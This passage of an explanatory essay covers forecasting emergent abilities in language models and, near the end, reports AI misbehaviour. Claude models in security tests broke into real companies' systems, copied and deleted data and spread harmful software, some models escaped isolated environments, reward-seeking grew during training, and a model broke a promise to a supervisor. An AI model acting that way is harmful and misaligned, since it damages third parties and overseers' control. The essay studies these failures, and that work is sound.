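The GPT-3 results fit the first formula fairly well. Krakauer and colleagues quote scores on three-digit addition of 1 per cent at six billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. By the formula, a model's total loss over the answer is the negative logarithm of its score, which gives losses of 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. A power law through the first two losses predicts a loss of about 0.34 for the largest model, or a score of about 71 per cent. A smoothly falling loss would therefore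 produce a jump close to the observed one from 8 to 80 per cent. But this calculation uses only two rounded scores and a formula that researchers applied after they had seen the jump, so it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They left the models' answers unchanged and counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct each one. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. The researchers also used all-or-nothing scoring with many more test questions. Even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, got some answers right more often than chance, and scores fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

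They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed abilities came. The emergent abilities that Wei had identified by hand appeared under only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules, and two all-or-nothing rules accounted for more than 92 per cent of them. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 families of models, there are also almost 90,000 combinations to search, so some jumps could be found by luck.

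### Creating a jump in vision models

If scoring can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one wherever they like. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on image-processing networks, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new score, the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff. For certain cutoffs, an "ability" to rebuild photographs suddenly appeared.

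"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports tests on networks that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with network size, but when a network had to classify three in a row correctly to earn a point, the curve looked like the one for a published emergent ability. Results were similar for networks that read handwritten digits.

These experiments prove that a scoring rule can produce a jump without any sudden change in the networks, but not that scoring rules produced every jump in language models. The paper states that some emergent abilities may be real. Public statements went further. "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric," Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives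 described Wei and colleagues' paper as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

Wei and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that all-or-nothing scoring might disguise gradual improvement. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in models whose scores were still near chance. They considered the scoring effect at best an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where an answer has no intermediate steps. Schaeffer and colleagues' account of multiple-choice scoring partly answers that objection. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think their work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

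### Gradual causes and sudden effects

A jump in ability may matter even if the scoring method fully explains it. A calculation with one wrong digit is wrong, and a computer program with one wrong line may not run. CSET argues that a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that can't do it at all, so the all-or-nothing score may be the more relevant measure. Similarly, people on the Millennium Bridge felt it begin to sway suddenly, although each additional walker had reduced its damping by about the same small amount.

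Windows on Theory compares the model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. A coach who measures the height can see success approaching. For many real tasks, especially long chains of reasoning in which one mistake ruins the rest, nobody knows in advance which smaller skills to measure. CSET adds that the smoother scores of 2023 came after the jumps they explained. Making an old graph look smooth does not show that such scores can forecast an ability in advance.

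Schaeffer and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a model changes abruptly whenever its score does. This weakens Wei and colleagues' definition if it means that emergent abilities appear abruptly. It does less to weaken the definition if it means that they can't be predicted from smaller models, because someone who has only those models' scores, all near zero, still can't extrapolate them.

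### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Some abilities seem to appear at a threshold even when researchers give partial credit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several, including answering questions about the chemical elements, translating between French and English, and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) present a more systematic case in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of up to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They compared each score with the model's pretraining loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or large and trained on less. Lourie and colleagues cite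 later work that extends this result to different architectures, provided the training data stay the same.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of examination questions and two of mathematical word problems, models performed no better than chance until the loss dropped to about 2.2, then improved gradually. A reading test with a similar multiple-choice format showed no threshold, so the type of question can't be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference.

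They rescored the two examinations in ways that give partial credit. The first was the probability the model gave to the correct option, and it showed the same threshold. The second was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options. Lower is better. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, who had used it to smooth out jumps in the LaMDA family. But a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

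(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Before the threshold, no model had a Brier score better than 0.75. A model's score can fall toward that value merely because the model becomes less confident in its wrong answers. A smooth improvement in the score may therefore mean that a model is learning to guess evenly rather than learning the subject.

Du and colleagues propose a new definition in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This also explains how a threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. If every model trains on the same amount of data, loss falls with the number of parameters N as E + A/Nᵅ, where E now includes the error due to limited data. An ability that requires a loss below η then appears at

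N = [A ÷ (η − E)]^(1/α)

If the exponent α is 0.3, an ability needs about ten times as many parameters as another ability whose threshold is twice as far above the floor E.

This is good evidence that some abilities have a real starting point, but weaker evidence of a leap, because scores climbed gradually once they began to rise. Du and colleagues tried the smoother scores only on the examinations, so the threshold for the mathematical problems, which require an exact final answer, could still be an effect of scoring. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so it does not transfer to another developer's models.

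### Identical models that differ only in their random seed

A model's initial parameters and the order of its training data depend on a number called the random seed. Researchers usually train one large model of each size, so a graph of score against scale normally includes one seed per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if they trained the same model many times with different seeds.

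Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size.

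Training only one model of each size can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that a model has a 30 per cent chance of learning a skill at one size, 50 per cent at twice the size and 70 per cent at four times the size. A developer who trains one model of each size will, about half the time, see every model fail up to a certain size and every larger one succeed. Another developer may see the change at a different size, or see a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded.

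Zhao and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the two groups. They replaced the score with the largest loss on any single digit of the answer, which changes smoothly if the model's probabilities do. The two groups remained. They then tested real language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the last layers of each model with random numbers 80 times, retraining it each time on news articles mixed with some MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10 per cent of the data, the versions with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the guessing rate. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25 per cent or more. The split also appeared in the loss on the test questions, but not in the loss on the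 retraining data.

The split can also be between two rules that both fit what a model has seen. To turn "the dog that can swim does bark" into a question, English speakers move "does" to the front, but a learner who had seen only simpler sentences might move "can", the first auxiliary verb. Zhao and colleagues trained models on sentences that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences that tell the rules apart. Models with three layers scored around 70 per cent. Models with six layers were more consistent, with most scoring 100 per cent and some scoring zero.

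These results count against both sides. Smoother scoring did not remove the difference between models that had a skill and models that lacked it, so the difference is real. But the size at which a skill appears in one series of models may be partly luck. No model with fewer than three layers often succeeded at adding long numbers, but models had to be much larger than that before most of them did. One small model's failure on a test is therefore weak evidence that models of its size can't pass. Most of these experiments used very small models, or larger ones with only their last layers replaced, because training a large model hundreds of times costs too much.

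### Changes inside a model during training

Scores measure what a model does but don't explain how it does it. Since 2025, several groups have looked for abrupt changes inside models during training, which is closer to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a public family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once. For most of early training, a model gave the correct continuation a very small probability. Then the probability jumped between one saved copy and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied by seed, and some of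 the smaller models never learned the task. All the models with at least 160 million parameters learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because the study measured probability.

The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each point. Before the leap, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another found the earlier copy of the sequence, and together they could solve the task. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers took the copy of the model saved just before the leap and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from just after it. This change alone gave the older copy most of the missing performance.

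They also built an artificial task in which each digit of the answer depended on 3 of 16 earlier digits. Loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped each time the model learned which digits mattered for one part of the answer. When the researchers steered the model's attention to the right digits from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once, so the difficulty was in finding those digits.

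Krakauer and colleagues want this kind of evidence, because "look back, find the earlier copy and repeat what came next" is far simpler than a list of the model's weights. But the tasks are also very simple, and the model still used many attention heads to do them. There may be no equally short description of how a model writes a computer program.

A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even if its skills arrive abruptly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) offer an explanation in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They grouped training examples by how a model's loss on them changed, and found that the average over all examples had hidden frequent breakthroughs within groups. Thousands of small steps at different times can add up to a smooth decline. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes the same effect in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, whose handling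 of phrases could change in clear steps while its overall loss fell gradually. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a sudden shift in the words a tiny model produced that its loss did not reveal, though a single model with 3.6 million parameters is weak evidence.

A slow change inside a model can also produce a sudden change in what it does. In an effect called grokking, a small network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets those right too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the visible jump as a delayed sign of a slow internal change. Windows on Theory describes a network that had to work out whether the number of ones among certain digits was odd or even. Its error dropped abruptly, although the weights on the relevant digits had been growing gradually.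 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, warns that internal changes and changes in behaviour need not happen together or be equally abrupt.

In principle, a researcher who tracked the right internal quantity could predict some abilities before any score changed, but it is hard to know in advance which quantity to track. Baherwani and colleagues identified the important heads by comparing a model before and after it gained the skill, and the procedure recommended in *From Approximation to Emergence* also begins with the visible event.

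## Forecasting a large model from small ones

Before paying to train a large model, a developer can predict what it will do only by studying smaller models and extending their trends. These predictions are usually accurate for loss but often wrong for test scores.

### Scores near zero leave no trend to extend

Even a tiny model gives the correct next token some probability, so its loss is informative. But a model that never solves a problem scores zero on it, whether it narrowly fails or fails at the first step.

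Suppose a developer has a test of 200 questions and two small models, trained with 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. The smaller model gets one question right. The developer fits an S-shaped curve to the two scores, in which every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, and extends it to 10²³ FLOPs. The forecast then depends on a handful of answers from the 10²⁰-FLOP model.

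| Questions the second model gets right | Forecast score at 10²³ FLOPs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 58% |

Three lucky answers can be the difference between forecasting almost total failure and forecasting success on most questions. Errors this large do happen. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted such a curve to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the family's 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100 per cent, but it scored 12 per cent.

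Researchers have tried several workarounds. Some fit the curve only to models that already score above chance, which requires larger models. Others replace the score with a smoother measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, but then they are forecasting a different quantity. A few have the model attempt each problem repeatedly until it succeeds, which can take an impractical number of attempts for a weak model.

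Scores well above zero may not follow a usable trend either. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that trained models on several text datasets. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) met this standard. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. The sudden jumps that prompted the debate over emergence are only one of these five ways an extrapolation can fail.

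The figure of 39 per cent describes one set of experiments and would probably differ in another. Lourie and colleagues looked at ten tasks that a second project had also used, and three of them scaled differently there. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in the first project but improved cleanly in the second. The first project offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's models showed no trend because their losses were too close together. So some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run their tests, and better practice may remove it. Lourie and colleagues point out that neural networks were notoriously hard to train until researchers learned to do it routinely.

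### Hinted scaling laws

A small model that scores zero on a hard test may still score something on an easier version. In November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University used such scores to forecast scores on the hard version. As with the sealed cells in the T2 investigation, a small test became informative once the experimenters changed its conditions.

Two methods start with a benchmark that has a worked solution for every problem, and show the model part of the solution before it answers. The first shows the beginning of the solution, reworded so that it does not give away the final answer. The second shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. The amount of help, H, ranges from 0 (the original test) to 1 (the complete solution).

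Next, they measure every small model at eleven levels of help. Their main example is Delphi, a public series of models trained on one data recipe with 12 compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. The test is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Without help, the Delphi models score close to zero until 10²² FLOPs. When shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scores above 7 per cent. Scores rise smoothly as either model size or the amount of help increases.

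They then fit a single curve to all these measurements. In its simplest form,

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(aC + bH + c))

where C is the number of zeros in the compute budget, so that 10²⁰ FLOPs counts as 20, and a, b and c are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The version they used also has a minimum and a maximum score. In this formula, help and compute can stand in for each other, and the ratio of b to a is the exchange rate. Suppose that a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOPs scores as well with H at 0.5 as a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs does with H at 0.25. An extra 0.25 of help is then worth ten times the compute. If that rate holds throughout, the 10²⁰ model with H at 0.75 will score the same as an unaided model trained with 10²³ FLOPs.

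The last step is to set H to zero and read off the large model's predicted score. The forecast depends on the exchange rate staying the same from the small models to the large one. When van Adrichem and colleagues plotted combinations of help and compute that gave equal scores, the lines were roughly parallel, as a constant rate requires, but they were closer to parallel for some model families and kinds of help than for others. They also cite a 2021 study by Jones of programs that play board games, in which the curve of performance against compute kept the same shape on larger boards and only shifted.

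Their best forecast used a third kind of help, in which a stronger "teacher" model, given the worked solution, influences the small model's choice of each token. H sets the strength of this influence. The table gives the forecast errors in percentage points, next to those of a standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores. The Qwen2.5 forecast averages the two methods that reveal parts of the solution.

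| What they forecast | Models used for the fit | Error with hints | Error without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi at 10²³ FLOPs on GSM8K (true score 25.9%) | Up to 10²⁰ FLOPs | Under 3 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters on AIME (true score 12%) | The two smallest | 3.0 | 88.2 |
| Median over all families and tests | Various | 4.3 | 21 |

The standard forecast for Delphi was too low by 13 points, about half the true score. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs, a tenth of the target's compute, reduced the error only to 12 points. The standard curve based on just the three smallest models was too high.

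These results are impressive, but they come from models that already existed. The researchers left the large models' scores out of each fit, but they had chosen the shape of the curve after looking at complete families. The accuracy also depended on training extra models. The original Delphi series had one model for most compute budgets, and the researchers trained more with different random seeds. The average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points with the added models and 10.2 without them. When they extrapolated Delphi beyond ten times the compute, one of the two methods that reveal parts of the solution gave forecasts well below the true score, and the other well above it. The average of the two was accurate, which may be partly luck. Delphi was also the only one of the five families designed for studying scale.

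A hinted forecast needs an existing test and, for each problem in it, either a known solution or a stronger model to supply hints. A developer about to train the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to use. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect suitable tests to become harder to write as models improve. Hints can help predict when a named ability will appear and how strong it will be, but they cannot reveal an ability nobody has thought to test, because there is no solution to show.

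Hints also help to compare weak models. One hinted attempt per problem ranked models with nearly identical scores about as accurately as five unaided attempts. But when scores are near zero, which model is better may depend on the measure. The researchers took seven models that scored between 1.7 and 3.0 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They ranked them by average score and by the share of problems each solved at least once in several tries. The two rankings agreed fairly well with five tries (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all with 50 (0.05).

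### Why small experiments mislead

Even for loss, small experiments can mislead when researchers tune them poorly. Tuning means choosing the settings of a training run, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on larger models, up to 268 million. With four combinations of settings per model size, they saw no law. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Other choices, such as which parameters to count, mattered less.

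Small models need so much tuning because fewer settings suit them. When Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random, 7.9 per cent of the draws for the 4-million-parameter model gave a loss close to the best they could achieve, compared with 28.1 per cent for the 134-million-parameter model. Someone who tries four random settings will therefore miss all the near-best ones about 72 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 27 per cent with the larger one. The small model then looks worse than it is, which exaggerates the improvement with size.

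Extrapolation enlarges errors caused by poor tuning of the small models. Suppose that the part of the loss above its floor falls by 20 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, but poor tuning makes it a tenth too high for the smallest model. If the next model is tuned correctly, a trend line through the two falls by 27 per cent with each tenfold increase. After five more such increases, the forecast for this part of the loss is 38 per cent too low.

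The floor, the error that remains at any scale, is even harder to estimate from small models because their losses are still far above it. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law repeatedly to different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart farther from it, because the estimates of the floor varied widely.

Lourie and colleagues show how this affects a real design choice, where to put a language model's normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network within a workable range. Developers took nearly three years to settle whether to put them before or after each main processing step. Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs using models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Using small models made this practical because, if data grows in step with parameters, one run with a billion parameters takes as much computation as 1,024 runs with 34 million.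 At the sizes they tested, placing the layers before each step worked better, which is also the usual practice today. When they extended the curves to larger models, placing the layers after each step eventually worked better if each design had its own floor, but not if both shared one. They could not tell from the small models which assumption was right, so they advise trusting a scaling law mainly near the data.

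### When equal loss means equal ability

A developer who has forecast the loss correctly still has to work out which abilities go with it. The best evidence for a close link comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who analysed more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They plotted each model's loss on the correct answers to test questions against its loss on ordinary text. Models trained on the same data fell along one curve:

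loss on answers = K × (loss on text − E₁)^κ + E₂

where K and κ are fitted constants and E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on those data can reach. Model size hardly moved the curve, and neither did the length of text a model could take in at once. Architecture made little difference either, although the study included both transformers, the usual design for language models, and Mamba, which processes text in a very different way. Changing the training data moved the curve a great deal. Even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it slightly.

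It follows that two models with the same training data and the same loss should have very similar abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on this result. A researcher choosing between two designs can pick the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing which abilities that loss will bring. A safety tester needs to know those abilities, and can infer them from the loss only if somebody has already tested a model with the same loss and training data. For a loss that no model has reached, the tester has to extrapolate.

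Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured loss on the answers, but a lower loss does not always produce a higher score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, one series of Mamba models never did better than guessing, though its loss followed the curve. Loss can therefore follow the curve before a usable ability appears.

Changing the training data breaks the link between loss and ability because loss is an average over a sample of text. A model that has read mostly computer code and one that has read mostly novels could have the same average loss on a mixed sample while being good at different things. Lourie, Hu and Cho found a milder case in models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large collections of text. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better on a reading comprehension test when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when the researchers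 measured it on computer code. This is probably because RedPajama contains code. Models trained on it predict code well, so a RedPajama model with the same loss on code as a C4 model may be worse at ordinary language.

Loss also stops predicting a model's abilities after later training, because that training can add abilities while hardly changing loss on ordinary text. The similar losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 showed this.

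### Forecasting agents before their later training

Later training matters most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a command line. A base model, which has completed only pretraining, usually cannot issue commands in the required form, so it scores near zero on agent tests even if it could solve the underlying problem. Developers still have to decide which base model to put through expensive further training.

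Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, start with a run in which a strong agent fixed a bug in a software project. They replay the run and repeat the project's tests after every change to the code. The first change that makes the tests pass is the decisive step. They then give the base model everything that happened before that step and measure how much probability it assigns to the change that worked, whether it can pick that change out from alternatives that fail, and whether it can produce a working change within a fixed number of tries.

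Yu and colleagues, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, applied these measures to ten base models and compared the results with the fully trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. The rank correlations were between about 0.87 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. One measure had a correlation of 0.96, which is about what you would get by swapping three separate pairs of adjacent models in a ranking of ten. Ordinary coding tests predicted the ranking much less consistently. The best of them had a correlation of 0.83, and HumanEval, a well-known test of writing short functions, had −0.39, so the base models that did better on it tended to make worse agents.

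The developers of the ten models had used different methods for later training, which could have influenced the ranking. Yu and colleagues therefore gave three of the base models identical further training. After it, the three models scored 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, in the order the measures had predicted. Three models are too few to show how accurate the method is.

The method predicts which base model will make the better agent, but not what score that model will reach or when it will first succeed at a given task. Like hinted scaling laws, it also requires that some agent can already do the task, because the opening part of a successful run is a kind of hint. The runs came from leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

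Near-zero scores on agent tests may also be due as much to the test as to the base model. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a system called ASAP, which adapts the software around a base model without changing the model's parameters. The model can then attempt whole tasks by continuing a text, as it did in pretraining. This lets researchers watch it explore, edit and test code at different stages of pretraining, and compare this with its behaviour after later training.

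Predicting which individual problems a model will learn to solve is harder than ranking models. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares the gains from separate reinforcement learning runs that began with the same base model. The runs tended to improve on the same problems, so the gains were not random. The best signal from the base model had a correlation of only 0.28 with the gains for one base model and 0.16 for another. A version that had already been through a different training run predicted the gains better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.28, but a developer training a base model for the first time has no such version.

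### Trends across released models

Forecasters can also follow the best published scores over time, ignoring how the models are built. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

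Epoch fitted a straight line to the scores of 13 reasoning models that had each set a record on release, the last of them in June 2026. Extended to 12 November 2026, the line reaches 168.0, with a 90 per cent prediction interval for the next record of 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), raising the record to 174, a figure Globaia also gives. That score was about six points above the line, or five months ahead of it. Because it was still just inside the interval, it is only weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

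In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace of improvement had nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, around the time reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived. If the best models had kept improving at the slower pace of models without reasoning, the record in November 2026 would have been about 146. The straight-line trend was a good guide while developers kept improving the same kind of model, but it did not predict the arrival of a new kind.

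This trend also differs from a scaling law because it tracks scores over time. More compute, better data and new training methods all contribute to it, so it cannot show what scale alone would do. The index also doesn't forecast particular abilities. Anthropic reports that its new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it out so that a computer can check every step, in 30 hours. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest index scores. Even an exact forecast of the score of 174 would not have been enough to predict either result.

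## Whether a new ability is the counterpart of a new failure mechanism

Bridge flutter and a language model's ability to do three-digit addition are both changes that smaller versions did not reveal, so it is fair to compare how well people can predict them. But flutter is a failure, while a new ability is often a benefit. The comparison also leaves out how a new ability leads to harm.

### What turns an ability into a hazard

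An ability becomes a hazard, a potential source of harm, only when combined with other factors. One is propensity, which is what a model tends to do unasked. Even without a harmful propensity, an ability can be hazardous if a person misuses the model. Another factor is access, meaning what the model can reach and who can use it. The rest are circumstances, such as the task, the safeguards in force and any setup mistakes.

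For a harm that a model can cause only by attempting something, the chance of it in a single run is

chance of harm = chance of access × chance of trying × chance of succeeding

where the second factor assumes that the model has access and the third that it tries. Ability mainly affects the third factor and propensity the second.

Suppose a company tests models' security skills by having them break into a practice machine, but mistakenly leaves the test environment connected to the internet. It tests a weak model first and a strong one later. The table gives hypothetical figures for attacks on real systems.

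| Model | Access | Tries | Succeeds | Harm per run | Chance of no harm in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% | 92% |
| Strong | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% | Practically zero |
| Strong but cautious | 100% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Strong, connection closed | 0% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The open connection and the tendency to attack were there from the start, but they had almost no effect until a model could attack successfully. After a hundred harmless runs with the weak model, the company would probably conclude that its test environment was safe.

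This is close to the pattern that Sibly and Walker found in bridges, where a factor that designers could once ignore grew until it determined whether the bridge stood. In the example, the new ability corresponds to the longer span, because it is what grew. The failure mechanism is the model acting on real systems through a connection that nobody meant to leave open. So a new ability is a poor counterpart to flutter, but it can make a neglected weakness decisive.

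### Security tests that reached real systems

Something very like the thought experiment happened in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth case, from January. In each case, a model had to retrieve a secret from a practice machine. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

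Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into third-party systems.

Access was clearly necessary, and Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The role of ability is less clear. The four models differed in many ways besides skill and faced different targets, so we can't tell from these incidents what a weaker model would have done in the same place.

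There is better evidence about propensity. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both are newer models, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain their lower rates. The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, but it stopped its attack once it recognised that the systems were real. That may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns. The simulation is also an imperfect guide, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

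In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as part of the simulation. It later found this reasoning biased and shifted its explanation partly from circumstances to the models' propensities. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to judge that the systems were real when they saw the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context. Making it clearer in the transcript that the situation was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, however, went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

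Anthropic does not regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend). It had already reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, but had underestimated how severe the consequences could be. Its tests before release did not reveal the problem because none had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

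Two other cases show that the factors in the formula are not independent. Anthropic's July report mentions that several OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment that really was isolated. Unlike a weak model, a strong enough one can therefore create its own access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a British government test where testers had deliberately given it internet access, so correcting the configuration error would have made no difference.

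### Leaving an ability out of the training data

A developer might instead try to prevent the ability from arising by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. But Claude Mythos Preview became strong at computer security without training on security tasks, which suggests that general training in programming and reasoning can supply much of the skill. Removing that training too would leave a model of little use for ordinary programming.

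Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on a hacking test when its developer trains it on everything, and 80 per cent when the developer leaves out the material on cyberattacks. If the previous model scored 40 per cent, leaving out that material undoes only a fifth of the improvement, even though it doubles the model's failures.

A single test could also understate the loss, which might be larger on harder attacks outside the test. Even a partial reduction may be worthwhile for a company that publishes its models' weights, since the company cannot withdraw access later. The Decoder quotes the AI Security Institute's warning that the security skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

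Removing a propensity by filtering the data can be difficult too. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from example answers written by another model. The behaviours included confusion about the date and, in a highly contrived scenario, blackmail. Deleting the examples that displayed an unwanted behaviour often reduced that behaviour surprisingly little. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, while deleting the prompts did not. The researchers do not know which features of the remaining examples passed the behaviour on.

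### Longer training and the influence of the grader

A change in what a model tends to do, if it works against the model's purpose, is more like a structural failure than a new skill is. Researchers have looked for such a change in reinforcement learning, where a grader, usually an automated program, scores a model's answers. A model that does whatever the grader rewards is called a reward-seeker. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that does what its developers intend.

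To test whether a model is responding to its grader or following a habit of style, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that the developer's leadership preferred double ones. Another copy's said the reverse. If both copies use the quotation marks that the grader supposedly prefers, the model is responding to the grader.

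They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence relative to each of the others increased from the earliest version to the latest. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

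Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could not complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

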